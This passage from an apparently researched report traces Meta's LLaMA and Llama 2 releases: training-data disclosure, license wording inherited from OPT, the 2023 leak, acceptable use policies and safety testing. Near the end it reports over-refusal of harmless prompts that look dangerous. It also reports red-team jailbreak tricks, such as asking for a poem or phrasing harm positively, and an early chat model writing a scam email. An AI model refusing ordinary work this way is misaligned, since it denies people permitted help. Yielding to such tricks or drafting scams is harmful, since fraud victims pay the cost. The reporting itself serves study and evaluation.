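| GitHub, computer code | 4.5% | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 |
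| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| Stack Exchange, questions and answers | 2.0% | 1.03 |

The paper also describes how the researchers filtered each source and removed duplicates, which gave outsiders enough detail to attempt a copy. In April 2023, the company Together and its partners published RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens that followed LLaMA's recipe. Nobody could have done the same from OPT's datasheet, which omitted the proportions of each source. But LLaMA dropped the datasheet format, and with it the questions about consent, personal information and unsuitable uses. OPT had answered those questions poorly, but readers could at least see that.

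LLaMA's researchers relied on OPT's logbook for their carbon comparison but published no logbook of their own. They reported that the 65-billion-parameter model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 processors. This figure appears to be calculated rather than recorded. At the stated speed of 380 tokens per second per processor, training on 1.4 trillion tokens would take 20.8 days without interruption, and the paper's total of 1,022,362 processor-hours also works out to 20.8 days. OPT's run lasted almost twice as long as a calculation of this kind suggests. Readers therefore cannot tell whether or how often LLaMA's training failed, although the acknowledgements thank three colleagues for help with "training stability".

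The LLaMA researchers also thanked Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, of the OPT team, for help removing duplicate data. They credited GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo for the model's design and did not name metaseq as their training software. OPT influenced LLaMA's release terms more visibly than its engineering.

### The two licenses compared

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* has the same 11 sections, in the same order, as its *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022). About 93 percent of the LLaMA license's roughly 1,600 words are identical.

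| Part of the license | Change from OPT-175B to LLaMA |
|---|---|
| Title | Name of the model |
| 1. License grant | None |
| 2(a). Banned uses | Omits a reference to access from embargoed countries |
| 2(b) to 2(d). Notices, security measures, added terms | None |
| 2(e). Export controls | New clause of about 120 words |
| 3. Attribution | Name of the model |
| 4 to 11. Disclaimers, liability, indemnity, termination and the rest | None |

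The later license kept the ban on surveillance research and Meta's right to revoke the license at will. It also repeated two mistakes. Both licenses call the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation the "General Data Privacy Regulation", and both describe "High-Risk Use" as "defined below" when the definition is in the section above. These shared mistakes suggest that the later license was adapted from the earlier one, since two lawyers working separately might both have banned commercial use but would be very unlikely to make the same two errors in the same places.

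Each item in the list of restrictions completes the phrase "You will not", but the new export clause ends with "will not disguise your location". Read literally, the double negative forbids users to be open about where they are. Whoever added the clause seems to have pasted it into the OPT text from another source without adjusting the grammar.

The shared text could still come from an older Meta form that both teams used, in which case LLaMA's text would not derive from OPT's. Meta released Galactica between the two under a Creative Commons license, which is some evidence against a company-wide default. Either way, LLaMA's developers used OPT's terms even though Galactica's looser ones were available. The wording does not show why. Galactica's bad reception may have made Meta more cautious, but the company's announcement of LLaMA did not mention Galactica.

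### The leak

Meta's application process restricted access to LLaMA for about a week. On 3 March 2023, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link for downloading the model by BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's code repository, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. James Vincent reported the leak in The Verge on 8 March. A Meta spokesperson told him that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Later that month, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a script that downloaded the files.

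On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop. On 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions. They reported abilities comparable to those of one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models at a modest cost, according to a copy of Wikipedia's LLaMA article at iiab.live.

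On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how weakly it was protected, and warned that it could be used for fraud, spam, malware and harassment. As an example, they noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked how Meta had assessed these risks before the release.

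The comparison was somewhat unfair, since ChatGPT was a finished product and Meta had stated in LLaMA's model card that LLaMA was not. But the question about risk assessment was a good one. The LLaMA paper has a section on bias, toxicity and false statements in the model's output, but it does not assess what a fraudster might do with the model or what would happen if the weights leaked. The senators asked for answers by 15 June. Meta does not appear to have published any, and six weeks after the letter it released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most businesses to use it.

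### Did gated access achieve anything?

One reading of these events is that the gate was never a real barrier, because Meta wanted many researchers to have the weights and a single copy was enough for a leak. If 1,000 recipients each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent. Verifying that applicants are researchers does little to prevent this, because researchers can also share files or have them stolen. Once the weights were on BitTorrent, Meta could remove individual copies but could not recall the model.

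OPT-175B had the same weakness, since Meta had approved hundreds of recipients, but few outsiders had the hardware to run a stolen copy. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 13 gigabytes, compared with 350 for OPT-175B, and the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single V100 processor while outperforming GPT-3 on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 35.1 and the 30-billion-parameter OPT only 26.1. Anyone could also legally download that smaller OPT, whereas access to every LLaMA required the form. Meta had applied OPT-175B's access rules to a model that far more people wanted and could run, at a time when ChatGPT had interested millions of people in language models.

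On the other reading, the terms still mattered to people who meant to obey them. A company could not build a product on leaked weights without legal risk. Stanford's researchers restricted Alpaca to academic research, citing LLaMA's license among their reasons. Vicuna's developers, who based their chatbot on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get Meta's weights elsewhere. RedPajama's developers wanted a version that businesses could use freely, which would have been less urgent if LLaMA's license had allowed commercial use.

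An unofficial April 2023 copy of the 7-billion-parameter model illustrates both readings. On its page, which reproduces Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* (2023), the uploader tells visitors to use the files only if Meta has already approved them and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it. Nothing on the page suggests that anyone checked. The uploader repeated Meta's rule but left each visitor to decide whether to follow it.

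The evidence for the second reading is good on commercial use but weak on spread. Gated access can have delayed general circulation by only about a week, and llama.cpp and Alpaca appeared within ten days of the leak. It mostly constrained people who would have told Meta what they were doing anyway, and it did little to prevent the harms in the senators' letter, since a fraudster has no reason to respect a license.

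## Llama 2 and after: commercial use, conduct rules and less disclosure

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, five months after LLaMA, and let businesses build products on it. The release consisted of base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and a version of each tuned for conversation, called Llama 2-Chat. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argued that releasing such models openly would benefit society "when done safely". They held back a 34-billion-parameter version because they had not had time to test it enough.

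For Llama 2, Meta replaced OPT's research terms with three documents: a commercial license, an *acceptable use policy* (a list of forbidden uses that the license makes binding) and a *Responsible Use Guide* with advice for developers who build products on the model. Meta included a model card but no data card or logbook. Naman Goyal of the OPT team and Ross Taylor, Galactica's first author, co-wrote the Llama 2 paper.

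### A license for almost every business

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives users a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, modify and distribute the model for any purpose the license does not exclude. Meta can end the license only for a breach, whereas it could end the OPT license at any time without a reason. People who wanted the files from Meta's Hugging Face page still had to supply contact details, but the license no longer required them to be researchers.

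A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in total in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. Meta can refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The wording supports this reading because the clause depends on a company's size, not on how it uses the model. But the clause affects very few companies. Only that month's users count, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later can keep using Llama 2.

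Meta also banned the use of Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model". The license is stricter on this point than OPT's, which let an academic train another research model on OPT's output. BigScience allowed such training with BLOOM if the new model carried the same use restrictions. Bans like Meta's were common among companies that sold access to their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found similar ones at Anthropic, Adobe and others.

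Another clause ends the license of any user who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringes the user's intellectual property. BLOOM's license has a similar clause, but it covers only patent claims. Under Meta's version, a newspaper that used Llama 2 and sued Meta over articles in the training data would have to stop using the model.

### The forbidden uses

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has four headings: breaking the law or violating people's rights, activities that risk death or injury, deception, and failing to tell users about known dangers of a product. These headings cover 25 items if each example of a crime is counted separately, while OPT's license bars six purposes and BLOOM's has 13 restrictions. All three documents ban illegal use, but they differ on most other subjects.

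| Subject | OPT-175B | BLOOM | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and nuclear uses | Banned | Not listed | Banned |
| Surveillance | Banned, including research | Not listed | Bans espionage and unlawful collection of private data |
| Medical advice | Not listed | Banned | Banned for unlicensed practice |
| Machine-written text | Not listed | Users must label it | Users must not present it as human |
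| Discrimination | Only if illegal | Banned, even if unintended | Banned in jobs, credit, housing and other essential services |
| Courts, police and immigration | Not listed | Banned | Not listed |
| Malware and spam | Only if illegal | Not listed | Banned |
| Running critical infrastructure | Not listed | Not listed | Banned |

Meta bars armies from using Llama 2 but lets licensed hospitals use it, which is roughly the reverse of BLOOM's terms. Meta's rules are also narrower than BigScience's in several places. For example, a company that publishes machine-written articles without a label breaches BLOOM's license, but it breaches Llama 2's only if it claims a person wrote them.

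The policy has no exception for research, so on a plain reading, a security researcher who tests whether Llama 2 can write malware breaches it. It is also unclear which version of the policy binds a user. The license refers to the policy by its web address, where Meta promises to keep "the most recent copy", so Meta could arguably tighten the rules for people who have already downloaded the model.

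No published comparison shows that Meta borrowed its list. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types and found much overlap, including between BLOOM's and Llama 2's. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues compared the pairs of consecutive words in licenses and found that most licenses shared at least 10 percent of these pairs with at least one other.

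Their example of similar restrictions is weaker evidence of copying, because the two clauses cover the same subject in almost entirely different words. BigScience forbade users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta forbade "the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals".

The wording of Meta's Llama 2 policy is closer to that of its OPT license in one place, where both cover anything that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third-party rights". Lawyers often use this phrase, so it is weak evidence that one text came from the other. The ban on military and nuclear uses is better evidence of continuity because BLOOM's license has nothing like it, though Meta expanded and reworded the ban for Llama 2.

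A common source could also explain the overlap with BLOOM. Klyman pointed out that websites and providers of public computers had long published acceptable use policies, and that in 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended that developers of language models do the same. Llama 2's license works like a RAIL in that it permits commercial use, forbids listed uses and still applies when the model is redistributed. But its user threshold and its ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models restrict competition, which BigScience's license does not.

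Like BigScience, Meta has difficulty enforcing its rules. Klyman thought such rules could still discourage misuse, since most companies and individuals are not malicious and may follow a clear policy even if nobody checks.

### The Responsible Use Guide

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) is a 22-page manual that covers a product's development from the first idea to public use. A developer first chooses a use, such as customer support, and assesses how the product could affect its users and other people. Meta suggested surveys, interviews and market analysis for this, and referred beginners to principles from the OECD and NIST.

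The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples suited to the product. This involves writing a policy on what the product may produce, preparing data that represents its users, training the model and testing the result. Meta cautioned that if developers remove all objectionable text from the data, the model may fail to recognize such material. For testing, it recommended automatic benchmarks, human judges and *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also advised developers to check whether an attacker could extract personal information from the model.

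Since a tuned model still makes mistakes, the guide next describes ways to filter its inputs and outputs. A developer can block certain prompts or add instructions to them before they reach the model. The simplest output filter is a list of banned words, but a list of sexual terms would also block some medical answers. A classifier, a program trained to recognize objectionable meaning, is harder to build but more effective. These filters need to work in every language spoken where the product is available, and Meta warned that it had trained Llama mainly on English.

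Once the product is public, users need a way to report problems, such as a thumbs-down button or a comment box. Meta advised developers to review these reports and use them to retrain the model. It also advised them to consider telling users about the model's risks and limits, and never to imply that a chatbot is human. Meta set up four channels of its own for reporting faults in the model, risky output, security bugs and violations of the use policy.

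The license binds users to the acceptable use policy but not to the guide, so a developer can skip the filters and red teaming without breaching the license. New America's *Responsible Use* objected that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in developers, and that the guide was too general to help even well-meaning ones. It suggested working through hypothetical products.

That criticism also points to a difference between the guide and OPT's logbook. When Meta reviewed the response to OPT in July 2022, it hoped its notes would give newcomers "a valuable behind-the-scenes look" at details that papers usually omit. The logbook shows what one team did when its training run failed. The guide gives general advice to people who will never train a large model, and it doesn't describe any product that went wrong. This suits readers such as a company building a customer-service chatbot, which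 has little use for notes on faulty processors, but researchers who want to know how Llama 2's training went have no equivalent of the logbook.

In the guide, Meta named OPT-175B and the first LLaMA as models it had given to scientists "through research releases", and cited such work as evidence of what open science can achieve. It presented OPT-175B as an example of access and did not mention the model's logbook or data card.

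### What Meta stopped disclosing about its data

Meta's disclosure of training data improved in one respect between OPT and LLaMA and then fell sharply.

| | OPT-175B (2022) | LLaMA (2023) | Llama 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 180 billion tokens | Up to 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Names of sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of each source | No | Yes | No |
| Standard questions on consent | Included, mostly answered "N/A" | Omitted | Omitted |

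Touvron and colleagues described Llama 2's data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from Meta's products and services. They had tried to remove certain sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals, and had given extra weight to the most factual sources, but they didn't name the sites or the sources. A table in the paper refers readers to the earlier paper for the first LLaMA's training data, where the sources are listed, but for Llama 2 it repeats the phrase about publicly available data.

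The paper does report statistics about the training text, which was 89.7 percent English and 0.17 percent German, the next largest identified language. Of the documents that contained gendered pronouns, 51 percent used "he" or related pronouns and 28 percent used "she" or related pronouns. A classifier rated about 0.2 percent of documents as likely to be toxic. Touvron and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data and found signs of inflated scores on two benchmarks.

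These figures help developers predict where the model will be weak, but they are not detailed enough for a writer to find out whether Meta used a particular book, or for anyone to rebuild the dataset as Together and its partners had done from LLaMA's table.

Touvron and colleagues said they chose the quantity of data to balance performance and cost, and emphasized factual sources to reduce false statements. Their description of the data doesn't explain why the sources are not named, but outsiders have suggested several reasons. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called the wording "more political than practical" in a paper that was otherwise so detailed. It suggested that Meta was collecting as much of the internet as possible before sites such as Reddit and Twitter restricted access.

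Competition is another likely reason. RedPajama had shown how quickly others could use a published recipe, and a company that forbids rivals to train on its model's output also has an interest in keeping the recipe private.

Copyright gave Meta another reason to say little about its training data. In July 2023, the month of Llama 2's release, three authors, Richard Kadrey, Christopher Golden and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over the data used to train Llama. Silicon Republic's *Meta trained Llama on copyrighted material, new filing claims* (2025) reported that their lawyers later alleged in a court filing that Meta had knowingly used pirated books. Meta asked the court to redact much of the filing, but the judge refused. TechRadar's *Meta purportedly trained its AI on more than 80TB of pirated content* reported allegations that employees had discussed ways to conceal how the company obtained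 its data.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they don't establish why the Llama 2 paper omits the sources. But they show that the phrase "publicly available" doesn't rule out pirated books, since those on open websites are available to the public too. Lawsuits also give developers a perverse incentive to describe their sources vaguely, because a list would give potential plaintiffs evidence and make a claim easier to bring.

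### What Llama 2 added

Meta disclosed far more about how it had made the model safer. It trained Llama 2-Chat partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, and Meta trained a second model to predict their preferences, then trained the chat model to produce answers that the second model rated highly. The paper describes the instructions these people received, the tests used to hire them and the categories of risk they covered. According to Klyman, these categories correspond closely to the acceptable use policy, so Meta was training the chat model to refuse to help with much of what the policy prohibited.

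More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, took part in red teaming. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by the average number of prompts producing a forbidden answer that each tester found per hour. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The paper also reports tricks that had worked on early versions, such as asking for a song or poem, or phrasing a harmful request in positive language.

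One experiment tested whether safety training made the model less useful. The researchers kept the same helpfulness training data, about 900,000 examples, and varied how much of a set of about 100,000 safety examples they added, from none to all. With more safety data, the model handled risky prompts much better, and its average helpfulness score did not change. It wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, but far more of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Meta's own scoring models produced the safety and helpfulness ratings, so the result depends partly on Meta's idea of a good answer.

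The largest Llama 2 base model gave toxic answers to 24.6 percent of the prompts in a standard test, compared with 21.8 percent for the largest LLaMA. The chat version's rate was 0.01 percent. Meta had chosen not to filter toxic text aggressively from the training data, partly because a model that has seen such text may be better at detecting hate speech. OPT's researchers had also found that their model was both toxic and good at detecting hate speech.

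Another example concerns scam messages, which the senators had complained about in LLaMA's case. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote one, and the final version refused. But Meta also released the untuned base models under the same license, so a fraudster could use those instead of the version that refused.

Llama 2's model card is less informative than LLaMA's. It fits on one page and, like OPT's, refers readers elsewhere for test results, which LLaMA's card included. Llama 2's card connects the documentation to the license by listing anything the acceptable use policy forbids as out of scope. It also lists use in languages other than English as out of scope, although the license permits it.

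Meta continued to publish carbon estimates, calculating that Llama 2's main training emitted 539 tons, all of which it offset. Meta said this excluded the power used for cooling. But the figures match a calculation using the same 10 percent overhead and average carbon intensity of American electricity that Meta had assumed for LLaMA, so they appear to include an allowance for cooling.

### Outside assessments and the term "open source"

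Independent reviewers have mostly criticized the undisclosed training data and the license. The European Open Source AI Index separately assesses each part of a release, including the training data and the software package, and checks whether approved open-source licenses cover everything. Its entry *Llama 2* describes the base model's data as "nowhere disclosed or documented".

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University, also examines what developers disclose about their rules for users. The 2023 edition cataloged the policies of ten leading developers. According to Klyman, all ten published their permitted and forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

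The strongest dispute was over Meta's description of Llama 2 as "open source, available for free and for commercial use", which Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023) quoted in its critique of the release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, replied in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. An open-source license may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity, but Meta's restricts very large companies and forbids certain uses. The organization accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions" and asked it to correct the statement.

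In October 2023, Joelle Pineau of Meta argued that existing licenses were not built for software that takes in vast amounts of outside data, according to an article copied in TechYes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023). This is a reasonable case for writing a new license, but it does not explain why the new license should exclude large competitors or why Meta should call it open source.

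The Open Source Initiative later published a definition of open-source AI that, as McDuff and colleagues summarized it, requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and testing and, where possible, the training data. The definition treats open-weight models as a separate category. Llama 2 would not meet the definition because of its data as well as its license.

### From Llama 3 to 2026

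Meta kept the same basic arrangement for later Llama models but changed some of the terms. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) noted, and tightened the wording on when products built with Llama must carry its branding. The Llama 3.2 license kept the threshold of 700 million users but measured it as of that model's release date, so a company that has outgrown the limit needs permission for the new version even if it may keep using an old one. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withheld the rights to the company's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.

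In August 2026, Meta's developer site listed models from a newer family, Muse, alongside Llama 3 and Llama 4. Meta still offered the Llama models under a community license and an acceptable use policy. The site also referred developers to what is now called the Developer Use Guide, which Meta had updated for Llama 4 with advice on agents and models that reason step by step. Meta covers training data in a general statement about its AI systems, which mentions trillions of tokens of public and licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had excluded data from its own products when training Llama 2.
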